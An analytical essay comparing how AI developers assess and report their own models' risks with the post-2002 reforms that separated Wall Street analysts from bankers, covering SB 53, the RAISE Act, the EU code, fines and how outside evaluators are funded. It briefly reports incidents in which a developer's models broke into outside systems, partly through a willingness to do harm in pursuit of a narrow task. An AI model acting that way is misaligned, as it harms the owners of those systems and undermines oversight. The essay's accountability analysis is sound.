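California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under the law, a risk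 is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

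SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It sets no general period for keeping old reports online and does not require anyone to compare an earlier assessment with what happened later. Regulation AC similarly does not require stock analysts to compare their past recommendations with later results.

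New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have made developers record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of the bill's text with wording modelled on California's law, which has no such rule.

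The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years and update a model report when events undermine its reasoning.

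The code is also the only one of the three to require something like an analyst's forecast. In its framework, a signatory has to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so someone could score its accuracy. But the estimate goes to the AI Office, the company does not have to publish the full framework, and the code does not require anyone to check later whether the estimate was right.

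The American rules may change. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have overridden significant parts of state law. After critics attacked the draft, Amodei acknowledged that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz.

### Developers as judges of their own products

AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest than Wall Street analysts, who rated other companies. A developer assesses its own product and then relies on that assessment to decide whether to sell it. Anthropic's August report even includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

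David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said were growing with the models' abilities. He wanted safeguards as strict as the nuclear industry's and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to.

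Robinson's account carries weight because he knew the reports from the inside. He complained of haste, whereas the SEC accused Blodget of insincerity. Publishing past predictions would expose rushed work only afterward, and would not give the reports' writers more time. OpenAI's reply contains nothing an outsider could check.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, attributes the pressure to competition. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that every leading company underinvests in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. If he is right, the bias comes from the market as well as from particular managers, and separating a company's testers from its sales staff would remove only part of it. Trading commissions put similar pressure on stock analysts.

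Anthropic's descriptions of its own incidents show how freely a developer can choose what to emphasise. The company wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it had described both faults in earlier system cards. Anthropic had therefore published a warning before the incidents came to light, but without committing to a prediction of where the behaviour would lead.

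The evidence of selective publication at OpenAI is weaker. According to Windows Central, *WIRED* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company had become more reluctant to release research on AI's harm to the economy. The report concerns economic research, not safety tests, and its sources may have had grievances.

Developers do publish bad news about themselves. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, disclosed the break-in it had first missed and let METR's criticism appear uncut. It was more candid than Merrill Lynch's internet analysts. But it found the fourth incident while preparing files for an outside reviewer, so at least some of its candour depended on that review.

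### How far this is from a track record

Set against what section II.2 required of the banks, and against the outcomes it left out, the record of AI testing looks like this.

| Part of a track record | Already public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date and model | Usually in system cards and risk reports | Details of some unreleased models |
| Tests and results | Many results, at the developer's choice | Enough detail to repeat them; tests nobody reported |
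| Conclusion | Ratings such as "low" | Fixed definitions that carry over between reports |
| Forecast | A few estimates and conditional claims | Probabilities, deadlines and defined events |
| Outcome | Incident disclosures | A link from each incident to the earlier judgment |
| Archive | Whatever each company leaves online | A common format and a duty to keep every version |

The most serious gap is in the forecast row. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works with METR, which has an interest in more outside investigation, but the wording of the August report's main claims supports her criticism. She recommends publishing much more of the underlying evidence so that scientists can reach their own conclusions and also judge the evaluators.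 She would prioritize this over verifying companies' current claims because the science is too young for anyone to know which claims to demand.

Developers can publish forecasts without revealing much about their work, which is harder to do with evidence. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could have published a probability that it would disclose, by the end of August, a case of one of its models breaking into an outside system. The forecast would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, and readers could have compared it with the outcome on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed such a case.

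## Separating analysts from bankers, and fining the banks

The rules of 2002 and 2003 barred bankers at every US firm from influencing analysts' reports and pay. The Global Settlement also required twelve banks to separate analysts from bankers more strictly and to make heavy payments. Afterwards analysts rated stocks much less generously, and their favouritism towards banking clients shrank most at the banks that had paid. It is less clear whether the payments or the separation caused these changes, which matters for AI because a legislature could adopt one without the other.

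### Fewer buy ratings

*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006) tracked ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. The sample covered 438,000 recommendations on more than 12,000 companies by 463 banks and brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. At one point buy ratings outnumbered sells by 35 to 1, but by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. Leaving holds aside, the share of buys had fallen from 97% to 75%. Before Rule 2711 took effect, the banks that later settled had issued only slightly more buys than other investment banks. In the ten months afterwards, they cut their buys much more than the other banks did.

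Some banks changed their mix of ratings in a single step. Institutional Investor reported that Morgan Stanley's ratings had been 64% buys, 36% holds and no sells. A year later, after the bank had redesigned its rating system, they were 33% buys, 45% holds and 22% sells.

In 2012 GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Six examined optimism, and five of those found fewer positive ratings, more negative ones, or both. The sixth, by Leslie Boni, sorted the sanctioned banks' ratings into high, medium and low and found them more optimistic after the settlement, but it did not adjust for differences between analysts. The other five studies cover overlapping years and many of the same analysts, so their findings are not independent.

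One of the five, by Jonathan Clarke and colleagues, covers November 2000 to December 2007 and includes independent firms, which neither underwrote shares nor advised on mergers. After the reforms, analysts whose employers advised a company gave fewer "strong buy" ratings than before, and fewer than independent analysts. The independent firms had no banking clients to please, so some of the optimism on Wall Street must have had other causes, such as trading commissions or honest enthusiasm.

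### Ratings of banking clients

Even if analysts became less generous overall, they could still have favoured their employers' clients. Madureira (2004) tested this in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, using ratings from July 1995 to December 2003. Before the rules, the odds that a new rating was optimistic were 50% higher if the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares. For example, if other analysts rated a stock optimistically 60% of the time, the underwriter's analysts would have done so about 69% of the time. After the rules took effect, the difference largely disappeared.

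Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, extended the comparison to December 2004 and found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue an optimistic rating, but were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. They must therefore have rated some stocks "hold" that other analysts rated "sell". That can hurt investors who are deciding whether to sell stock they already own.

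Michaely and Womack's returns left open whether affiliated analysts were deliberately biased or companies chose banks that honestly liked them. British data help answer this. Every company listed in London had to retain a sponsor, usually tied to an investment bank, to advise it on disclosures to the market. Carapeto and Gietzmann's *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations* (2006) measured how quickly analysts changed their ratings after a company's annual results. Affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade. The companies' choice of banks cannot easily explain this, because a company has little honest reason to prefer a bank whose analyst is slow to pass on bad news. The gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts became much smaller after the Global Settlement.

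*Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD* (Chen and Palmon, 2022) also found that analysts now treat good and bad news more evenly when they revise ratings. The comparison spans both Regulation FD and the settlement, so it cannot isolate the effect of either one.

### The fined banks and their competitors

Researchers can use the firms outside the settlement to estimate what would have happened at the twelve banks without it.

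Guan, Lu and Wong (2011), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts’ Research Biases*, compared 1998 to 2001 with 2004 to 2007 and left out the two years in which the rules were changing. They scored each rating against other analysts' ratings of the same company:

relative optimism = % of other analysts who are less favourable − % who are more favourable

If an analyst rates a stock "hold" while ten others issue three buys, five holds and two sells, the score is the 20% who were less favorable minus the 30% who were more favorable, or −10 percentage points. The average score fell from −1.5 to −7.1 points at the ten banks that settled in 2003 and rose from 0.2 to 3.9 at other investment banks. Guan and colleagues then adjusted for the analysts' experience, their employers and the companies they covered, and used independent research firms as the baseline. Relative to those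 firms, the score fell by 9.8 points at the banks that settled and by 0.3 at the other investment banks, and the second change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result is less certain than the usual significance test suggests. The settlement applied to whole banks, and analysts at the same bank share managers and policies, so a strict test should allow for similarities among them. When Guan and colleagues did this, the fall in relative optimism was no longer statistically significant. A simpler measure, the average rating on a scale of one to five, still showed a clear fall of 0.37 points. The comparison group is also weak. The sample has only 95 yearly observations of research-firm analysts before the reforms. The settlement then paid for independent research, and the number of research firms in the data rose from about ten a year to as many as 47. The settlement therefore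 probably helped change the group meant to show what would have happened without it.

The score also measures general optimism and does not separate clients from other companies. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compares the two groups, using recommendations from 1998 to 2009. It counts an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Most earlier studies counted mainly share underwriting, so they would have missed the conflict of interest when an analyst's bank earned merger fees from a company.

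Corwin and colleagues subtracted the median rating of all analysts covering a stock from each analyst's own rating. If most analysts rate a stock "hold" and one rates it "buy", that analyst is one level above the median. In simplified form, their comparison is:

affiliation bias = average for affiliated analysts − average for unaffiliated analysts

effect of the settlement = change in bias at sanctioned banks − change in bias at other banks

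Suppose, hypothetically, that the bias fell from 0.20 to 0.04 levels at sanctioned banks and from 0.20 to 0.18 at the others. The change at the other banks would represent the effect of industry-wide changes, including the SRO rules. The estimated effect of the settlement would be −0.16 − (−0.02), or −0.14 levels.

Both groups of banks had favoured their clients before the settlement. Afterwards, the bias at sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, according to Larocque's summary of the study, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. At other banks, affiliated analysts remained strongly biased, issuing more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts. Corwin and colleagues concluded that the SRO rules alone had been largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement.

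This seems to contradict Kadan and colleagues, who found that affiliation no longer affected how likely analysts were to issue optimistic ratings. But they pooled all the brokers, so if the sanctioned banks supplied many of the affiliated ratings, improvement at those banks could have hidden a lack of improvement at the others. Corwin and colleagues also had five more years of data and defined clients more broadly.

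They found that some bias remained at the sanctioned banks just after the settlement, but it came from analysts who had worked there before. Newly hired analysts showed none. The bias shrank as new analysts replaced the old ones, and it was gone by the end of the sample. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased throughout.

| | Sanctioned banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the settlement | Biased towards clients | Biased towards clients |
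| After it, analysts already employed | Some bias left | Biased |
| After it, newly hired analysts | No bias | Biased |
| End of the sample, 2009 | No bias | Biased |

If ongoing pressure from bankers had been the only cause of the bias, separation should have changed old and new analysts at about the same speed. The old ones changed more slowly, which may reflect habit or sincere attachment to companies they had known for years. New hires elsewhere were biased too, so inexperience doesn't explain the difference. Something about the sanctioned banks must have changed, and Larocque suggests it was their culture, hiring or training. Consistent with this, Guan and colleagues found that the fall in relative optimism was no longer significant when they kept only analysts present both before and after the reforms. But this restriction removed two thirds of the analysts, so the smaller sample may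 fully explain the loss of significance.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Buy ratings began to fall in mid-2000, two years before the first SRO rules. Share prices were falling too, and analysts tend to downgrade companies whose prospects have worsened. Barber and colleagues credit the reforms with only part of the drop in the buy-to-sell ratio from 35:1, and their data end before the court approved the settlement. The drop is therefore poor evidence that any one rule worked.

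The crash explains much less of what Corwin and colleagues found. They compared analysts who rated the same stock, and bad news about a company reaches all of them. The crash could account for the result only if falling prices made analysts at sanctioned banks, but not at other banks, harsher on clients in particular, and if that effect kept growing for years after the crash.

Publicity is a stronger rival explanation. According to Guan and colleagues, the sanctioned banks' relative optimism began to fall in 2002, before the settlement was binding. That year, New York's attorney general published Merrill Lynch's e-mails and the SRO rules were introduced. The rules applied to everyone, so they can't easily explain why these banks moved first. Their managers may have been reacting to investigators and headlines, or preparing for terms they expected to sign.

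The change of rating scale is the hardest to rule out. Many firms replaced five levels, from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with three. If affiliated analysts had rated clients "strong buy" where others gave "buy", merging the two levels would erase that gap even if no analyst had changed their mind. The new scale also made banks review all their stocks at once and move some they had been hiding under "hold" to "sell". Madureira found signs of this relabelling. Investors had treated a "hold" from the big banks as bad news before the rules, but not afterwards.

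In *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response*, Tseng and Wilson (2019) studied ratings issued around mergers and share offerings. Optimism fell mainly among analysts whose employers had switched to a three-level rating scale, and it generally fell further for those with the strongest conflicts of interest. Eleven of the twelve sanctioned banks switched immediately after the reforms, so Tseng and Wilson consider it very difficult to separate the effect of the new scale from the settlement's other effects at those banks.

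Corwin and colleagues tested whether the change of rating scale drove their results and report that it did not. The contrast between old and new analysts also supports this, since analysts at the same bank use the same scale. But the new scale may itself have been a result of the reforms. Once firms had to publish the percentage of their ratings in each category, a bank with no sell ratings looked bad, and some banks may have responded by redesigning their scales.

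*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) compares analysts in the United States with analysts in countries where the settlement did not directly apply, looking at those whose employers advised companies on mergers. After the settlement, these affiliated analysts' extra optimism in the 180 days around a merger announcement fell significantly more in the United States. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before an announcement, when a bank may still be competing for the work. The comparison probably understates the settlement's effect, because some of the foreign analysts worked under the new rules too. Carapeto and Gietzmann point out that American banks applied the rules to their operations worldwide.

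### Fines, separation or both

Together these checks make it likely that the settlement reduced favouritism at the twelve banks, but they do not show which part of it did so. Every sanctioned bank paid a fine and had to accept all the other terms, including the publication of past forecasts. No bank paid a comparable fine under the ordinary rules or adopted the full separation without a fine, so comparing sanctioned banks with the others cannot show how much each measure contributed.

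Corwin and colleagues favour deterrence as the explanation, arguing that the investigation and punishment led the banks to expect worse consequences for biased ratings. Critics at the time doubted the deterrent effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* reports their complaints that only two analysts had been fined and that the firms had admitted nothing. But besides paying fines, each bank signed a letter setting out the regulators' findings in detail, and Madureira notes that the letter stayed on the bank's permanent disciplinary record for use in later cases. IR Impact's *Missed opportunity* (2003) predicted waves of class actions, with the named banks more exposed than their competitors. Regulators also watched the largest firms most closely.

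Inspection records show that firms outside the settlement did not always follow the ordinary rules. GAO counted ten cases between 2005 and 2010 in which FINRA took enforcement action over conflicts between research and banking. The five against sanctioned banks mostly concerned disclosure. Three of the five against other firms concerned bankers influencing analysts' pay, which the SRO rules already forbade. Ten cases are too few for a reliable comparison, but they are consistent with the idea that the same rule had less effect on firms that had less to fear.

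The barriers required by the settlement occasionally failed. FINRA examined the sanctioned banks 36 times and found problems in eight of those examinations, three of which involved the structural reforms. One bank's system for blocking electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months. Investor advocates told GAO that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. Two of the independent monitors accepted that physical separation had limits, but their reports suggest that it reminded both sides they weren't supposed to talk.

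Japan offers some evidence on separation without an American-style settlement. From May 2004 its securities dealers' association barred analysts from the work of underwriting and banking departments, including pitches. Kato (2017), in *アナリストカバレッジと株式発行コスト* ("Analyst coverage and the cost of issuing shares"), examined 1,407 earnings forecasts for companies that sold new shares between 1998 and 2007. On average, the forecasts were too high by 0.38% of the company's assets before the rule and too low by 0.14% after it. The average size of the error fell from 1.30% to 1.01%. This suggests that separation can help by itself. However, the study has no comparison group unaffected by the rule, and the gain in accuracy is borderline statistically significant after controlling for other factors.

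A better American test may now be possible, because when the court released the banks from the remaining terms, it removed the chaperones but did not refund the fines. If favouritism returns at those banks and not at their competitors, separation had probably helped to reduce it. If it doesn't return, the terms may have become redundant, or the newer analysts may have kept the habits they learned while the terms applied.

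### Less bias without better forecasts

The studies GAO counted are much less encouraging about quality than about optimism. Only one of three found that recommendations had become more profitable to follow. Of four that measured how strongly investors reacted to ratings, one found a stronger reaction and three found it weaker or unchanged. GAO lists two studies under the accuracy of earnings forecasts, but only one reported on accuracy, which it found had declined. The other found less overestimation, which is a result about bias.

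Guan and colleagues found lower accuracy at the sanctioned banks. They ranked the analysts covering each company from 0, the least accurate, to 100. The sanctioned banks' average fell from 62.6 to 58.7, while the research firms' rose from 53.1 to 56.1. After adjustments, the sanctioned banks had lost 5.2 points relative to the research firms. The result also held for errors measured directly, which, unlike a ranking, do not worsen merely because competitors improve. The banks' buy recommendations did not become more profitable relative to those of the research firms.

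Guan and colleagues suggest that research departments lost money when banking stopped paying for them. Analysts may also have learned less about companies once they could no longer work on deals. The study has no direct evidence for either explanation, but both give reason to expect that rules meant to block pressure will sometimes also block money or knowledge. An institutional investor told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

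Kadan and colleagues found that ratings had become less informative overall. Buy ratings became more informative as they became rarer, but hold and sell ratings became more common and less informative. A three-level scale also gives analysts no way to mark a favourite, and after the settlement many began naming "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that top picks were more likely to be stocks of banking clients, yet had greater investment value than ordinary buy ratings. The same recommendation can therefore reflect both real knowledge and a preference for clients.

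### Separation inside an AI developer

At an AI developer, the staff who test a model and write its risk report are like the analysts, and the managers who gain from an early launch are like the bankers. Under rules like the SROs', testers would report to someone without sales or launch targets, receive no bonus for a release and publish their findings without the launch managers' approval. Terms like the settlement's would also give testers a separate budget, require a witness or a written record whenever launch managers discuss results with them, and install an outside monitor whom the developer could not dismiss on its own.

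| Step at an AI developer | Closest rule for analysts | What happened in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Testers report outside the launch team | Bankers may not supervise analysts (all firms) | Bias persisted at firms outside the settlement |
| No bonuses tied to launches | No pay for specific banking deals (all firms) | Bias persisted there too |
| Testers control what they publish | Bankers may not approve reports (all firms) | No study isolates this rule |
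| Recorded contact, separate budget, outside monitor | Sanctioned banks only | Bias fell, alongside the fines |
| Large penalties for named companies | Sanctioned banks only | Bias fell, alongside the separation |

Reporting lines are the easiest of these to change, but the evidence from finance that changing them alone helps is weak. A developer that moved its testers to a new department would resemble a bank under the SRO rules, because in both cases the person at the top still wants the business. A bank could also upset one client among hundreds without much harm to its business, whereas a developer may depend on a single family of models for most of its income.

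AI testers' pay would be harder to separate from their company's commercial success than analysts' pay was at the banks. Several people told GAO that even at the banks, analysts knew a negative rating could hurt the firm's banking profits and therefore their own pay. Employees of AI developers often hold shares or options in the company, so a delayed launch can cost a tester money even if no manager interferes. A developer could pay its testers more in cash and less in shares, but no study of analysts shows how much that would help.

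Control over publication has to include control over which tests to run. The settlement stopped bankers from choosing which companies analysts cover, because a bank can avoid a bad rating by never asking for one. The equivalent at an AI developer is a head of testing who can order a test and publish its result even if the launch team thinks the test is unnecessary. The company would still need to remove details that would help attackers or competitors. Security staff could decide what to remove and keep a record of each removal, a record California already requires for redactions in published documents.

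A complete barrier between testers and the rest of the AI company would be a mistake. Stock analysts could study a company from its accounts and public statements, but testers need the engineers who trained the model to explain what was in its training data and why it behaves oddly. The fall in accuracy at the sanctioned banks is another reason for caution, although its cause is uncertain. Separation should restrict testers' contact with launch and sales managers, but not with engineers.

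At the sanctioned banks, the last of the bias disappeared only around 2009, as new analysts replaced old ones. AI developers release new models within months, so they cannot wait for staff turnover to change a testing department. They could instead appoint its senior staff from outside the teams that build and sell the models. This suggestion is a guess based on the results for newly hired analysts, because nobody knows whether the banks removed the bias by hiring different people or by training them differently.

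### What a violation costs an AI developer

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, while the Commission's 3% maximum is $600 million. The first ten banks in the Global Settlement owed an average of $87.5 million each in penalties and surrendered gains, not counting their payments for independent research and investor education.

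The American caps are far above the fines that NASD imposed under Rule 2711, but still small for the largest developers. Bias persisted among the firms that faced only NASD fines. The European maximum is closer to what the sanctioned banks paid, though a maximum deters companies only if they expect the Commission to use it.

None of these laws makes a developer separate its testers from its launch managers. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess serious safety risks when they report a danger, much as the 2003 rules protected analysts who criticised a banking client. It also lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a company that wrote separation into its framework could face a penalty for ignoring it. But the company could also remove that commitment, provided it published the change.

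The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it does not punish sincere over-optimism. Fining people for honest mistakes would discourage them from publishing judgments. In 2003, regulators largely avoided this problem by targeting the arrangements that had let bankers influence research, such as their role in analysts' pay. An AI law could likewise penalise a launch manager's interference with a risk report, whether or not the report was wrong.

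Regulators would also need a way to tell whether separation had reduced bias. Corwin and colleagues could measure this because several analysts rated each stock and many had no tie to the company. The AI equivalent would be to have several outside evaluators rate the same model on the developer's own risk scale, then subtract their median rating from the developer's. METR's reviews provide one such outside opinion for some of Anthropic's claims, but with a single reviewer, a gap could come from the reviewer's caution as easily as from the developer's optimism.

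The finance evidence supports combining strict separation with penalties large enough for a company to notice, and it suggests that new reporting lines alone would do little. Even both together would mainly correct a bias towards reassuring conclusions. They would not give testers better ways to measure what a model can do, and at the sanctioned banks, earnings forecasts, which could be checked against actual results, became slightly less accurate.

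## Who pays for independent research and independent evaluation

The rules that separated research from banking revenue left banks with less money for research. Regulators then tried two new ways to fund it. The Global Settlement made the sanctioned banks buy research from outside firms for five years and give it to their customers. The European Union later made fund managers pay for research separately from the trades brokers carried out for them. Outside evaluators of AI models also need funding from people with no stake in the result, but they need access to unreleased models as well.

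### The analysts who left

At one large investment bank, analysts' median bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while base salaries stayed near $175,000. In *Regulations and brain drain*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2019) examined whether star analysts left as a result. They defined stars as analysts whom *Institutional Investor* had ranked that year or in either of the previous two years. The share of stars at investment banks who left sell-side research each year rose from 5.1% in 1995–2001 to 11.8% in 2004–2007. At firms with little or no banking business, the rate stayed at about 12%, though those firms employed very few stars.

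Lost banking bonuses probably explain part of the increase in departures. After the reforms, 13.0% of star analysts left each year in the industries that raised the most money from share sales, against 8.4% in those that raised the least. More of those who left also went to hedge funds and other investment firms. Li and colleagues could not fully rule out that banks had pushed some of them out to save money.

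The study measured how much analysts' reports moved prices, not how accurate they were, so it does not show that the most accurate analysts left. The departing analysts' recommendation changes moved prices more than those of other analysts covering the same companies, but their earnings revisions had no clearly larger effect. Both their recommendation changes and their earnings revisions moved prices more than their replacements' did. Part of the difference may reflect fame. The share of stars who ranked in the top tenth for forecast accuracy was slightly below the 10% expected by chance.

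The reform also hurt some companies that had done nothing wrong, including companies that lost analyst coverage. Within a year, the firms that had lost star analysts had assigned a new analyst to only 57% of the companies those stars had followed. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2015), a doctoral dissertation, found that banks lost underwriting business in the industries their stars had covered, and that companies going public with those banks paid more for capital.

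### Research that banks had to buy

Supporters of making banks buy outside research assumed that firms without investment bankers gave better advice. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, tested this on recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. Independent firms' buy ratings beat the banks' by an average of 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 points a year. The gap widened after technology stocks peaked in March 2000, and it was largest for companies that had recently sold shares. But the banks' hold and sell ratings did better than the independents', by about 4.5 points a year. This pattern is consistent with banks being slow to downgrade failing companies.

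Bank analysts did better in other comparisons. Casey (2013), in *Do independent research analysts issue more or less informative recommendation revisions?*, found that independent analysts' rating changes moved prices less, and that portfolios built on bank analysts' advice generally earned more. In Li and colleagues' data, analysts at firms with little or no banking business made less accurate and more optimistic earnings forecasts. That group includes brokers who relied on trading commissions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of independence. Still, regulators had better evidence that banks' buy ratings were biased than that independent firms would do better work.

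Customers began receiving the outside research in July 2004. The money came to nearly $90 million a year and supported an estimated 60 to 70 firms, according to Time (2009). Consultants approved by regulators picked the suppliers, which kept the banks from choosing friendly ones but added to the cost. The consultant at UBS earned $1.6 million for about 3,700 hours of work over two years.

Few private investors looked at the reports. *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a 2005 post on the blog Crossing Wall Street, quotes a news article on the consultants' findings. Goldman Sachs had spent $8 million, and its three websites for the research drew at most about 722 visitors a month. At Credit Suisse First Boston, which had spent nearly $10 million, 110 retail customers used the site in its first year. Scott (2009), in *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer*, cites a *Wall Street Journal*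 report that put the number at 16 in one year. These counts understate the research's reach, because brokers read it and could pass it on to clients. The banks did little to advertise it, and GAO counted two enforcement actions against sanctioned banks for failing to disclose that it was available.

*Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) found that reports funded by the settlement appeared to be of lower quality than other reports by the same firms. The funded reports got worse in the later years, when the firms no longer expected the money to continue. Differences in talent between firms cannot explain the gap, because the same firms produced both sets of reports. A more likely reason is that nobody with money at stake was judging the work. The banks had to buy it whether or not it was good, and customers got it for free.

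Five years of guaranteed income created suppliers of independent research but no lasting demand for it. When the requirement ended for most of the banks in July 2009, only a few planned to keep buying. Some suppliers had already looked for other customers. Ross Smith Energy Group, a Canadian research firm, was moving into investment banking, and Argus had joined a scheme to cover small companies that paid for their own coverage. Both moves brought back a conflict of interest that the settlement was meant to avoid. By 2012, spending on independent research was on course to fall 24% below its 2008 level, according to a Reuters report summarised in Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades*.

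### Making investors pay separately

Fund managers had long paid for research through the commissions on their trades, and their clients bore the cost without seeing it. MiFID II, a European directive on financial markets that took effect on 3 January 2018, required brokers to price research separately. Fund managers had to pay for it out of their own profits or from a budget agreed with clients, and to show that it helped them invest.

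Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, compared European companies with American and Canadian ones from 2015 to early 2019. Fewer analysts covered European companies after MiFID II took effect in 2018, but those who remained made more accurate earnings forecasts. Fang and colleagues compared the same analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after 2018, so the improvement cannot come simply from weak analysts losing their jobs. Recommendations also moved prices more, but this result was no longer statistically significant when they matched the analysts and companies more closely.

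Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota of Columbia University reached a similar conclusion with data from 2014 to 2018. They reported in IR Magazine that coverage fell by 7.67% and forecast errors by 18.02%. They attribute the better forecasts to stronger competition among analysts, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. But a study by the consultancy Risk Control found that research budgets and prices had fallen and that quality had not systematically changed.

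Researchers disagree about which companies lost coverage. Fang and colleagues found the largest losses among smaller companies and those with few institutional shareholders. *MiFID II Unbundling and Sell Side Analyst Research* (2019) found them among larger, older companies that already had many analysts, where losing one matters less. Economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found no material evidence that small and medium-sized companies had lost research relative to larger ones (Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo, in *MiFID II Research Unbundling*). ESMA's *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020) adds that the recent rise in companies with no coverage seemed to continue a long-term trend.

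Experienced analysts left, as they had in America. Institutional Investor's *The Equity Research Brain Drain* reports an estimate that European and American banks and brokers lost 7,500 years of combined experience in the three years after MiFID II. Meanwhile, fund managers hired more analysts of their own. Only their employers see their work, so some research became unavailable to other investors, including private ones.

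The EU and Britain have since relaxed these rules. In 2021 the EU again let fund managers combine payments for research and trading, if the research covered companies worth less than €1 billion. Its Listing Act of 2024 removed that limit, and member states had until June 2026 to write the change into national law. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority allowed joint payments from August 2024 and extended the option to managers of pooled funds in May 2025. Managers who combine payments must still agree how to work out the cost of research and regularly assess whether it is worth the money, so neither the EU nor Britain has fully restored the old system. Both made these changes out of concern that smaller companies were losing research coverage, though the evidence on this is divided.

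The two experiments suggest that who pays for research matters less than whether the payer can reject bad work. Fund managers could stop buying research under MiFID II, and most of the studies found that the remaining research improved. Quality fell under the settlement, when the banks had to keep buying. But buyers who are free to stop also buy less, and they have little reason to pay for research that mainly helps other people.

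### Who funds outside AI evaluators and who lets them in

Most of the benefit of an AI evaluation goes to people who would never pay for one. A company choosing a chatbot might buy a test of how well it answers customers, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Donors, governments and AI developers therefore fund most of this work.

| Evaluator | Money | Access to unreleased models | Publication |
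|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free model use and computing credits from developers | By agreement with the developer | Own reports, some subject to the developer's approval |
| Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception | Philanthropic grants at first; also works with developers | By agreement with the developer | Own papers and sections of developers' system cards |
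| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | By voluntary agreement | Own reports and sections of system cards |

METR has said that it accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, sometimes in credits for using its models, and that no payment depends on the result. Paying regardless of the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors who hope to be invited back still have a reason to please the developer, just as stock analysts had a reason to please companies that might hire their bank for the next share sale.

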